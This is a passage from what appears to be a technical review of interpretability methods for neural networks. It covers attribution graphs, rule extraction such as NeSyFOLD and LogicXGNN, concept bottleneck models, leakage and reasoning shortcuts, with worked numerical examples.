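If Dallas is 1, the input to "Texas" is 2, so "Texas" is at its maximum of 1 and Austin is 4. Lowering Dallas to 0.9 changes neither, so the gradient is 0. The activation-times-gradient score is therefore also 0, which would imply that Dallas contributed nothing. But ablating Dallas takes "Texas" from 1 to 0 and Austin from 4 to 0.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) scores links with ordinary gradients, which could miss a case like this. Arora and colleagues reduce the problem by replacing each nonlinear step with a fixed multiplier, equal to the step's output divided by its input on that prompt. Here "Texas" turns an input of 2 into an output of 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. The score for Dallas is then 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4, which matches the ablation.

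Ablation has its own blind spot. Suppose the prompt also mentions Houston, which feeds "Texas" with the same weight as Dallas:

| Active cities | Gradient score for Dallas | Fixed-multiplier score for Dallas | Drop in Austin when Dallas is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Dallas and Houston | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When both cities are active, ablating either one changes nothing because the other keeps "Texas" at its maximum. The effect appears only when both are ablated. The fixed multiplier divides the credit equally between them, which seems sensible but doesn't predict what happens when only one is ablated.

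Transcoder features have no maximum, so the direct links in an attribution graph avoid this kind of saturation. However, a feature's threshold can make the weight of a link differ from the effect of ablating its source. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.6 from each of two sources. Its activation is 1.2, and each link has a weight of 0.6. Removing one source leaves an input of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 1.2 to 0, a drop of twice the link's weight.

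### Steps missing from the graph

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Attention is one of the main reasons for failure. The graphs show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

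Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. If a prompt mentions Michael Jordan, this suppression may be why the model answers at all, yet the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

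The cross-layer design can also remove steps that the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each increasing the activation of the next. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misdescribes the computation if the original model does strengthen the concept step by step.

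### From one prompt to many

A graph that held for all prompts would be more useful than one for "Dallas" alone. The transcoder's weights don't change between prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues tried to find general links in them. But millions of features write to and read from the same list of numbers, so some pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together, and those links have no effect in practice.

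They therefore adjusted each weight V for how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

If the features never activate together, the adjusted weight is 0 however large V is. The adjustment made many more of the strongest links understandable, but it also brings back the weaknesses of co-activation graphs. Some tiny weights became strong links mainly because their features often occur together. And if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the adjustment hides the inhibition.

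General links were clearer within a narrow task. For sums of two numbers below 100, features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, were linked to features for totals ending in 5. Interventions on the sum 36 + 59 partly confirmed this. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, giving 98 instead of 95.

### Naming the relation

Even a well-tested link in an attribution graph has only a weight and a direction. A reader of the Dallas graph supplies the rest:

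| Link | What the measurement supports | Relation a reader might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | "Dallas" raised "Texas" | "is a city in" |
| Texas → say Austin | "Texas" raised "say Austin" | "has as its capital" |
| Capital → say a capital | "Capital" raised "say a capital" | None, since this is a step towards an answer and not a fact about places |

The model may not represent "is the state containing" anywhere along the first link. Its "Texas" features might activate whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, even in a question about the city's mayor, because the two names often occur together. Other features, such as those for the word "state", would then have to represent that the question is about a state. Comparing how active the "Texas" features are across prompts that ask different things about Dallas would help distinguish these possibilities.

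The case for naming the second link is stronger. A relation such as "has as its capital" should hold for other places too, and replacing "Texas" with "California" did produce the right capital. Lindsey and colleagues also tried places that aren't US states, and some of these needed stronger activation before the answer changed. They suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the steps the model was using, so "has as its state capital" may be a more accurate name for what this part of the model computes.

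## Relations expressed as logical rules

A logical rule expresses relations in the words "if", "and", "or" and "not", unlike an attribution graph, which uses weighted links. To find a rule, researchers turn each concept into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of an input, such as "contains a cabinet". They build a table with a row for each input, a column for each predicate and a final column for the class. A learning algorithm then searches for rules that predict the class from the predicates. Because the algorithm uses only this table, a rule can fit well even if the network combines the concepts in some other way.

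### From filters to default rules

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, extract rules from networks that recognise scenes such as kitchens and bedrooms. Their predicates come from the filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. A filter is a unit that the network applies at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of responses. NeSyFOLD reduces each map to one number, a, and gives each filter a threshold, θ, based on its values of a for the training pictures:

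a = √(sum of the squared responses)

θ = 0.6 × average of a + 0.7 × standard deviation of a

The predicate is true of a picture if a is above θ. Suppose a filter has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, so its threshold is 9.5. The predicate is then true of pictures with values of 9.6 and 30, and false of one with 9.4. This step loses information that the original network's later layers could use, since they received the full responses.

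An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M then learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. The standard example is "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin". Suppose "cabinet" is true of 900 kitchens and 300 other rooms. If the user's limit allows one mistake for every three correct cases, the algorithm keeps "cabinet" as the default. It then looks for conditions, such as "bed", that distinguish the 300 other rooms from the 900 kitchens. The same procedure can find exceptions to the exceptions. The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the class.

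### Naming the filters

NeSyFOLD names only the filters that appear in the rules. For each one, it takes the ten pictures with the strongest responses and compares the region where the filter responds with objects that people have outlined:

score = pixels of the object inside the region / all pixels in the region

It adds up the scores for each object, rescales them, and names the filter after every object whose score is close enough to the top score. Numbers distinguish filters with the same name, such as "bed1" and "bed2".

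Padalkar and colleagues call this score intersection over union, but it ignores the part of the object outside the region, so it favours large objects. If 600 of a region's 1,000 pixels fall on a wall that covers 20,000, the score is 0.6. The formula used in Network Dissection would give 600/20,400, or about 0.03. This may be why one rule set in the preprint, *NeSyFOLD* (2023), has names numbered up to "wall15". Another rule set classifies a picture as a forest road if "building9" is active, with some exceptions, and as a desert road if "building5" is active. Either these names are wrong or the network relies on surprising evidence, and we can't tell which from the rules alone.

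### The kitchen rule

The published example of a rule before and after naming concerns bathrooms:

Before: class 2 if filter 54 and not filter 3 and not exception 1

After: bathroom if bathtub and not bed and not exception 1

In a 2023 workshop paper, also titled *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta print a named rule for kitchens, in which each name likewise stands for a numbered filter:

kitchen if cabinet1 and not exception 1 and not exception 2 and not exception 3

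exception 1 if not cabinet4 and not cabinet8

exception 2 if bed1 and not cabinet2

exception 3 if countertop-toilet-sink1 and not cabinet5 and not cabinet6

They translate this as a kitchen having cabinets, no bed and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. The translation is stricter than the rule. Substituting the exceptions into the first line gives:

kitchen if cabinet1 and (cabinet4 or cabinet8) and (cabinet2 or not bed1) and (cabinet5 or cabinet6 or not countertop-toilet-sink1)

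The rule therefore classifies a picture as a kitchen if cabinet1, cabinet2, cabinet4 and bed1 are active and the countertop filter is not. The translation also merges six filters into the word "cabinets". These filters presumably respond to different things, since the rule needs all of them, but their names don't show how they differ. The full set for kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms has nine rules that use 13 different filters, eight of them named "cabinet". It classifies 80% of test pictures correctly.

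A program called s(CASP) can print a justification for each decision. For a picture of a forest road, the justification for that label is essentially that "trees2" holds, there is no evidence of "house4", and there is no evidence of an exception, because "trees3" holds. "No evidence" means only that the filter's response did not exceed its threshold, so a house could still be in plain view.

The order of the rules also matters. The sixth rule in the same set classifies a picture as a forest road if "road2" is inactive. This makes little sense alone, but the rule applies only to pictures that the first five rules did not classify. An explanation that quoted only the sixth rule would therefore leave out most of the reason for the classification.

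These justifications, like MYCIN's list of rules, are faithful to the program that applies the rules, which here is the combined model. They are much weaker evidence about the original network, because the rules have replaced its later layers.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Padalkar and colleagues measure the rules' accuracy, their fidelity to the original network and their size, which is the number of conditions they contain. They also tried the method on networks that they had retrained with Elite BackProp, which ties each class to a few strongly responding filters. The results are averages over five runs:

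| Task | Original network's accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Size | Fidelity, retrained | Rule accuracy, retrained | Size, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 93% | 92% | 28 | 93% | 92% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 85% | 84% | 49 | 87% | 86% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 64% | 131 | 70% | 67% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 46% | 42% | 131 | 49% | 44% | 65 |
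| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 85% | 99 |

ERIC, an earlier system that also extracts rules from filters, did worse on average across seven datasets. Its rules had an accuracy of 72% and a size of 211, compared with 75% and 120 for NeSyFOLD without retraining. But for ten kinds of room, even the best rules agree with the network on 46% of the pictures, so they are a poor guide to its decisions. That figure also depended on learning the rules from only the 10% of pictures in each class that the network classified most confidently. The workshop paper had reported 23%.

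Retraining makes the rules much shorter, but the network they describe is no longer the original one. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, take this approach further. They blame the lost accuracy on turning the responses into true or false values after training, so they train the filters to give nearly binary values from the start. Each class gets a few filters, chosen by their response or at random, and training pushes the value

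s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − θ))

towards 1 on pictures of that class and towards 0 on the others, unless the filter also belongs to another class. The new rules were on average 9% more accurate and 53% smaller than those from Elite BackProp, and came within 3% of the original network's accuracy.

The gain may make the concepts less informative. Training pushes a filter assigned to "kitchen" to respond to every kitchen, with or without cabinets. If the naming step then labels the filter "cabinet", the rule "kitchen if cabinet" will seem to be about cabinets, although the filter mainly detects kitchens.

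Padalkar, Lee and colleagues also describe the final column of the table as the "target class", which suggests that it holds the correct label rather than the network's answer. If so, the algorithm searches for rules that classify pictures well, and any agreement with the network is a by-product. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, largely drop the aim of imitation. They add a layer of nearly binary concepts to a vision transformer and use the rules for the final classification. Their rules are about 5% more accurate than the standard transformer, so the two must sometimes give different answers.

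In the workshop paper, the researchers trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then tested its filters with a rule they wrote themselves, "beach if sand and water". The rule was true of 690 out of 1,000 beach pictures, though the network had never trained on beaches. This suggests that the filters respond to sand and water in new settings. But the test used only beaches, so it doesn't show how many lakes with sandy shores would also satisfy the rule.

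### Two rules that fit the same data

Rules have the same weakness as the fire engine imitator: even perfect fidelity would not establish that the network follows them. Suppose a network answers "kitchen" only if it detects both a cabinet and an oven, and that every picture in the data has either both or neither:

| Cabinet | Oven | In the data? | Network | Rule A: kitchen if cabinet | Rule B: kitchen if oven |
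|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| No | No | Yes | Other | Other | Other |
| Yes | No | No | Other | Kitchen | Other |
| No | Yes | No | Other | Other | Kitchen |

Both rules match the network's output on all the data, so they have perfect fidelity, but neither correctly describes how the network works. They give different results when a cabinet appears without an oven. Two predicates allow 16 different rules, and four of them fit the data: A, B, "cabinet and oven" and "cabinet or oven". An algorithm that favors short rules will choose A or B and omit a condition that the network uses.

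The problem grows quickly with more predicates. The workshop paper's set for three kinds of room has 13 filters, which allow 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations of true and false. The 2024 paper used a test set of 3,000 pictures for these rooms, which can cover at most 3,000 of those combinations and probably covers far fewer, because many pictures share a combination. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes research on a network's internals as a cycle of taking the network apart, describing the parts and validating the description, for example with interventions. NeSyFOLD's fidelity score compares answers on existing pictures and involves no intervention.

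### Rules about arrangement

Each predicate in NeSyFOLD describes a whole picture, so its rules can't express "the circle is left of the square". Inductive logic programming can. This older branch of machine learning searches for rules over facts about objects and the relations between them. Take two invented pictures:

| Picture | Facts | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is a circle, b is a square, a is left of b | Yes |
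| 2 | c is a circle, d is a square, d is left of c | No |

The search starts with a rule that says "yes" to everything and adds conditions until it excludes picture 2. Requiring a circle doesn't help, and neither does requiring a square, because both pictures have one of each. Adding the relation does:

yes if the picture contains A and B, A is a circle, B is a square, and A is left of B

Bettina Finzel, Anna Saranti and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a graph neural network trained on Kandinsky patterns, simple pictures of coloured shapes arranged by a known rule. Their benchmark contrasts symmetric figures with non-symmetric ones. They used existing explanation methods to rank parts of each figure by their relevance to the network's answer, then learned rules from the most relevant parts. The ranking connects the rules to the network, which a table of facts alone would not do.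 Because the arrangement is known, the researchers can also compare the learned rules with what a person would expect.

A rule learned from contrasting arrangements is better evidence than the photograph test for "part of", which lacked such contrasts. In the invented example, the presence of a circle and a square can't explain the answers. But the algorithm can only use the relations it receives. If the circle were also higher than the square in picture 1 and lower in picture 2, "above" would fit just as well as "left of".

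The thesis by Ferreira dos Santos also has a rule stage, where a multimodal model, which handles both pictures and text, supplies the concepts and relations. This should help with concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as the telephone in "phoning", but it also makes the rules harder to attribute to the original classifier. If the multimodal model finds a telephone in a photograph, the rule "phoning if a person holds a telephone" can be accurate on Action40 even if no unit in the classifier responds to telephones. Accuracy on Action40 or CIFAR-10 therefore measures how well the rules sort pictures, and a claim about the classifier would need a separate test.

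### Fidelity on the explanation people see

Graph neural networks classify graphs, such as molecules, in which bonds connect atoms. The network gives each atom a list of numbers and updates it several times using the lists of neighbouring atoms. It then averages the lists and uses the result to classify the molecule.

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, object to how researchers have evaluated rules for these networks. Two earlier methods, GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, learn rules over hidden concepts, measure fidelity on those concepts, and only then draw a fragment of a molecule to represent each one. A rule may therefore fit the network well even if the drawing, which is what a chemist reads, is wrong. GraphTrail sometimes draws impossible fragments, such as a ring containing a hydrogen atom. Geng and colleagues traced this to a function that matches atoms by their order in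 a list, an assumption that a comment in GraphTrail's code marks as incorrect.

Their corrected measure, data-grounded fidelity, treats an earlier method's concept as true only if the drawn fragment appears in the molecule:

grounded fidelity = Σ w × (1 if the rules and the network agree, otherwise 0) / Σ w

The sums cover all test inputs, and w gives more weight to inputs from rarer classes. If an input satisfies the rules for both classes or for neither, it counts as a disagreement. The scores fell for both earlier methods:

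| Dataset | GLGExplainer, hidden → grounded | GraphTrail, hidden → grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 57.5% → 31.1% | 84.7% → 79.8% | 82.7% |
| Entry to the brain (BBBP) | 52.5% → no rules | 97.2% → 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% → 39.0% | 73.9% → 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Anticancer activity (NCI1) | 58.1% → 9.6% | 68.7% → 60.0% | 73.8% |
| Film casts (IMDB) | 53.5% → 0% | 66.7% → 35.4% | 74.2% |

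The paper's introduction gives 66% as GraphTrail's hidden score for mutagenicity, but this is its grounded score in the detailed results.

GraphTrail dropped from 97.2% to exactly 50% on BBBP because all its fragments were chemically invalid. None matched a real molecule, so the rules gave every molecule the same answer, which scores 50% when the two classes have equal total weight. A chemist who saw only the 97.2% figure would have trusted drawings that contained no information about the network's decisions.

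LogicXGNN avoids impossible fragments by taking its predicates from the data. Each predicate combines the shape of an atom's neighbourhood with a pattern of on or off values, found by comparing a few of the atom's numbers with thresholds. One decision tree chooses those numbers and thresholds, and another learns rules that predict the network's answers. Further trees describe the predicates in terms of atoms and bonds, for example by requiring one oxygen atom at a certain position and at least one carbon–oxygen bond.

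The drops within each earlier method support the objection better than the gaps between methods do. LogicXGNN's predicates can count as true through either a matching fragment or a learned description, while the earlier methods required a matching fragment. Geng and colleagues also report their best result across several tree depths. Part of GraphTrail's loss comes from a programming error, and fixing it might change the ranking but would leave the general objection intact.

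Two other results show why even grounded fidelity should be interpreted carefully. In the artificial dataset, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. LogicXGNN recovered this full rule, which Geng and colleagues present as a success. But the network classified only 80.5% of these graphs correctly. A network that followed the rule exactly would have classified them all correctly, so the recovered rule describes the data better than it describes the network. Two other types of network were only 47.5% accurate on the same dataset, yet LogicXGNN's rules matched all of their predictions. Those networks probably assigned every graph to the same class, which any method could reproduce.

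### Scoring a formula on the network itself

Symbolic XAI, which Thomas Schnake and colleagues published in 2025, calculates how much a logical formula about the input contributed to one prediction, without fitting a second model to imitate the network. It first divides the prediction into contributions from single features and from combinations of features, for example by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. In the simplest version, a formula's relevance is the sum of the contributions from the combinations that make the formula true.

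Suppose a model scores the sentiment of "not bad", with these invented results:

| Words kept | Model's score | Contribution of this combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.8 |

The contributions add up to the full score of 0.6. The formula "not and bad" has a relevance of 1.8, while "bad without not" has −1.0. A list of scores for separate words would not show that the positive answer depends on the two words appearing together.

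These values come from the network's own responses, so they give evidence of influence that a fitted rule does not. The formulas concern parts of the input, such as words or image patches, so a high score for "not and bad" doesn't locate a concept of negation inside the network. The scores can also depend on what replaces a removed word. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, from four for two words to more than a million for 20, so an exact calculation is practical only for short inputs or grouped features.

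## Models built to reason through linked concepts

Most of the methods so far describe an existing network, so the description may not match what the network computes. Engineers can avoid this mismatch by building a model that computes its answer from named concepts and the links between them.

### The concept bottleneck

The simplest such design is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network, f, turns the input x into a list of concept scores c. A second step, g, usually a single linear layer, turns those scores into an answer y:

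c = f(x)

y = g(c)

The main practical attraction of this design is that a person can correct a concept's value without retraining the model. Suppose g scores the Western Grebe as 2 × red eyes + long neck, and a photograph gets 0.1 for "red eyes" and 0.9 for "long neck". The grebe's score is 1.1. A birdwatcher who can see that the eyes are red can set that concept to 1, which raises the score to 2.9.

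People label the concepts as well as the answers in the training data, and training minimises

loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. All the links in this model run from concepts to answers. It has no links between concepts, and it considers one object at a time. Later designs relax these limits in different ways.

### Concepts about pairs of objects

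Whether someone wins at rock-paper-scissors depends on the other player's hand, so a model that looks at one player at a time can't predict the winner. Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, use concepts that can apply to several objects at once, such as parent(Abe, Homer). The designer supplies a template that lists the concepts relevant to each answer. For "grandparent" it is

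grandparent(a, b) from parent(a, u) and parent(u, b)

The model tries every available person as u, scores each case and keeps the highest score. With invented numbers, and with "and" taking the smaller of two scores, the calculation for Abe and Bart looks like this:

| u | parent(Abe, u) | parent(u, Bart) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lisa | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The answer is 0.8. Because the model takes the maximum, the calculation translates into "there is someone who is Abe's child and Bart's parent".

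Barbiero and colleagues tested several versions on seven datasets, including pictures of hands playing rock-paper-scissors, drawings of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and citation networks of scientific papers. On the two picture tasks, standard bottlenecks had an AUC between 51% and 55%, where 50% is chance. A relational version that learns rules reached 98.8% on rock-paper-scissors and almost 100% on the puzzle, while an unrestricted relational network reached 100% and 98.8%. On Citeseer, one of the citation networks, the rule-learning version classified 66.8% of papers correctly and the unrestricted network 68.3%.

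To test corrections, the researchers added enough noise to make half the concepts wrong, then corrected them. On the puzzle, all three relational versions rose from about 50% to 100%, while no standard bottleneck got above about 60%. On rock-paper-scissors, a relational version with a multilayer answer step rose from 51% to 82%. A linear version didn't improve, because winning depends on the combination of both hands, which a weighted sum can't represent. The rule-learning version reached 100%, but the researchers had also corrected its rules, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of correcting concepts.

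### Links that spread a correction

The relational template comes from the designer. Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead learn links between concepts during training. The links form a table of weights, A, which is the same for every input. In each round, the model mixes a concept's score with those of its neighbours:

new c = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) c)

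Here, I links each concept to itself, D contains each concept's total link weight, and σ is a nonlinear function. The model normally runs three rounds, each with its own table.

Suppose a graph has only two concepts, "wings" and "feathers", joined by a link of weight 1, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. Every entry in the mixing table is then 0.5. If a photograph of a bird scores 1 for "wings" and mistakenly 0 for "feathers", both scores become 0.5 after one round. Correcting "feathers" to 1 makes both scores 1, so the correction also strengthens "wings". This helps when the two concepts occur together. But a photograph of a bat, which has wings and no feathers, would also get 0.5 for both, so the "feathers" score used in the answer step would partly measure wings.

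On the CUB-200 bird pictures, adding the graph raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.0%, still below the 81.2% reached by a linear classifier that used the image features directly, with no bottleneck. The gains were smaller for animal photographs (95.2% to 95.3%) and chest X-rays (66.4% to 66.8%). The concept scores got slightly worse on the bird pictures, with AUC falling from 70.4% to 68.3%, as one might expect if the links blur neighbouring concepts.

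Correcting concepts by hand also helped more with the graph than without it. Some of this evidence is weak, because for datasets without concept labels the correction depended on knowing the right answer. If the model misclassified a picture of a jay, the researchers added to its concept scores the average difference between the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified jays. Someone correcting concepts to identify the species couldn't do this, because they wouldn't yet know it was a jay. The results for birds and X-rays with labelled concepts are more relevant, because the researchers changed only the concepts that the model had got wrong.

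Two further experiments raise doubts about how much any particular link matters. Xu and colleagues replaced the learned graph with 50 pairs of related concepts suggested by ChatGPT, and accuracy on the bird pictures was 77.7%, compared with 77.1% for the learned links. In another model, they tested links one at a time and deleted those that could be removed without lowering performance. This cut the graph from 679 links to 239 and raised accuracy from 80.0% to 80.4%, so a link can be part of the computation without contributing anything useful to the answers.

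### Links that a mask permits

CREAM, from Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, takes its links from a graph that the designer draws. The model multiplies its weights, W, by a mask, M, of ones and zeros:

output = activation((W ⊙ M) × input + b)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and b is a list of learned constants. A zero in the mask blocks a connection whatever happens in training. For example, in a model that classifies pictures of clothing, the classes "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" can use the concept "tops" but not "shoes".

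Links between concepts work less directly. Each concept has its own hidden numbers, and a link from "clothes" to "tops" means the model computes the "tops" score using the hidden numbers for "clothes" rather than the "clothes" score. Correcting the "clothes" score therefore leaves "tops" unchanged, unless the software works backwards from the corrected score to the hidden numbers and then runs the model forwards again. Kalampalikis and colleagues provide a way to do this, which in the simplest case requires limiting each concept to one hidden number.

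They tested CREAM on clothing pictures with two sets of concepts, on CUB-200, and on CelebA, where the task is to detect smiling from seven other facial features. The last column in this table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that received the true concepts:

| Task | Unrestricted network | Standard bottleneck | CREAM, concepts only | CREAM with side channel | True concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
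| Clothing, 8 concepts | 92.7% | 91.2% | 57.1% | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 92.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 74.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 100% |
| Smiling, 7 concepts | 78.5% | 79.3% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 84.5% |

A side channel is a route to the answer that bypasses the concepts. Even without one, CREAM stayed within four points of the unrestricted network on three of the four tasks. Correcting all seven facial features let the version with a side channel match the classifier that used the true concepts. On the clothing tasks, CREAM needed fewer corrections than other models to reach its best accuracy, because only six or nine concepts link directly to an answer.

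### The case for built-in links

If the answer passes only through the graph, the links are part of the computation by construction. In CREAM without its side channel, the mask guarantees that the "shoes" score can't affect the "T-shirt" score, so no experiment is needed to establish this. There is also no second model that might agree with the first only by coincidence, which was the main problem with rules learned after training. No other design offers a stronger guarantee that a link reflects what the network computes.

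The guarantee holds only if the model cannot bypass the concepts to reach its answer and the concept scores carry no information beyond the concepts they name. A design can easily fall short of this, as Barbiero and colleagues' rule-learning version does. It applies a readable rule to the concepts, but it chooses the rule for each input using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe a concept in more detail than a true-or-false value. The rule may describe the last step exactly, but the reason the model chose it stays hidden.

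### Leakage

The eight-concept clothing task has ten equally common classes. Four of them, such as trousers and bags, have a combination of concepts to themselves. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share one combination, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots share another. A classifier that knows only the true concepts can do no better than guess within each group of three, so it gets an average of one class in three right there, and its best possible accuracy is

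(4 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 60%

The standard bottleneck scored 91.2%. It could only do this if its concept scores contained more than the concepts. Researchers call this leakage, and Kalampalikis and colleagues measure it as

leakage = max(0, model's accuracy − best accuracy possible with the true concepts)

which here is 31.2 points.

Graded scores make leakage possible. If the "tops" score is 0.7 for T-shirts, 0.8 for pullovers and 0.9 for shirts, the concept will look correct every time, since all three are tops, but the answer step can tell them apart by the exact value. As the researchers corrected more of the standard bottleneck's concepts by hand, its accuracy fell towards 60%, because each true value overwrote the leaked information. Two models that round concepts to true or false scored 52% and 58%, below the limit.

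Kalampalikis and colleagues then tested which parts of CREAM prevent leakage. Leakage was 30.3 points with links between concepts but no mask on the links to the answers. Making the scores of mutually exclusive concepts add up to 1 reduced leakage to 7.6 points, and masking the links to the answers reduced it to zero.

A measured leakage of zero does not rule out leakage. The mask still lets "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" use the "tops" score, and a linear step could separate the three classes by that score alone if it were, for example, 0.7 for one, 0.8 for another and 0.9 for the third. The result shows that CREAM did not gain enough accuracy this way to exceed the 60% possible with the true concepts. It scored 57.1%, so errors in the concepts could also have offset some leakage. The measure is also zero for every model, however much its scores leak, when the true concepts allow 100%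 accuracy, as with the birds and the eleven-concept clothing task.

### Side channels

CREAM's side channel gives each class an extra number that the model computes from the picture without using any named concept. On the eight-concept clothing task, the channel raised accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, nearly the level of the unrestricted network. To limit the model's reliance on this channel, training randomly switches the whole channel off with a probability the designer chooses.

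Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how far the answers still depend on concepts:

concept share = contribution of concepts / (contribution of concepts + contribution of side channel)

An information source's contribution is the average reduction in the model's error when that source is available. The concepts' share of the total contribution was 0.80 for the eight-concept clothing task and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the other three tasks. The researchers recommend keeping this share above 0.5, the point at which the concepts and the side channel contribute equally.

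Some decisions can depend entirely on the side channel even when the average is 0.80. The concepts can narrow a picture down to "tops", but only the side channel, or leakage, can distinguish a shirt from a T-shirt. When the researchers shuffled the side channel's values between pictures, accuracy on this task fell by 35 points, compared with about one point for birds. The explanation "shirt, because it is a top" would omit the part of the computation that ruled out a T-shirt.

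High accuracy also does not show that a model relies on its graph. When up to 55% of the concepts were removed from the bird task, CREAM's accuracy hardly changed because the side channel made up for the missing concepts. When training rarely switched off the side channel, the concept share fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were removed.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Even without leakage or a side channel, a model's concepts can mean something other than their names. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem, which it calls a reasoning shortcut. It mainly affects models that receive rules and correct answers but no concept labels, because their concept detectors learn whatever makes the rules produce the right answers.

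One of the review's examples is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Suppose its two detectors have swapped meanings:

| In the picture | "Pedestrian" score | "Red light" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Go |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Red light only | 1 | 0 | Stop |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Stop |

Every answer is correct, and the table covers every possible situation, so more training data of the same kind can't reveal the swap. But the explanations are wrong. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the model's stated reason for stopping is a red light. The swap can also become dangerous if someone reuses the detectors with different rules. An ambulance that used them with a rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

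Marconato and colleagues describe a shortcut as a remapping, α, that turns the true combination of concepts, g, into the combination the model predicts. The remapping must alter at least one combination and still satisfy

rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data

If the data cover all combinations and the detectors can learn any remapping, it is easy to count the possibilities. When M combinations lead to the same answer, the model can assign each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M options. In the car example, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so the number of remappings that fit is

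1¹ × 3³ = 27

One of these is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

### When the rules determine the concepts

The rules determine the concepts when there are no shortcuts, which happens if every answer is compatible with only one combination of concepts. If the car had to output 2 × pedestrian + red light, for instance, the four situations would give four different answers, and swapped detectors would produce wrong ones. A theorem in the review covers the general case. If there are no shortcuts, a model that predicts the answers as well as possible on unlimited data must have the right concepts. The theorem assumes that each picture determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the model can't give an answer full probability while dividing probability among concepts that imply different answers.

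Limits on the detectors can also rule out shortcuts. Take two handwritten bits, where the answer is 1 if they differ (XOR). A detector that processes both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If the same detector has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the answer is instead the sum of the bits, that shortcut fails too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

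The choice of training examples and tasks matters as well. Suppose a model reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns only from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Counting every way to read these four digits gives:

| What the model learns from | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
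| The two sums and the two products | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Sums, products and which digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

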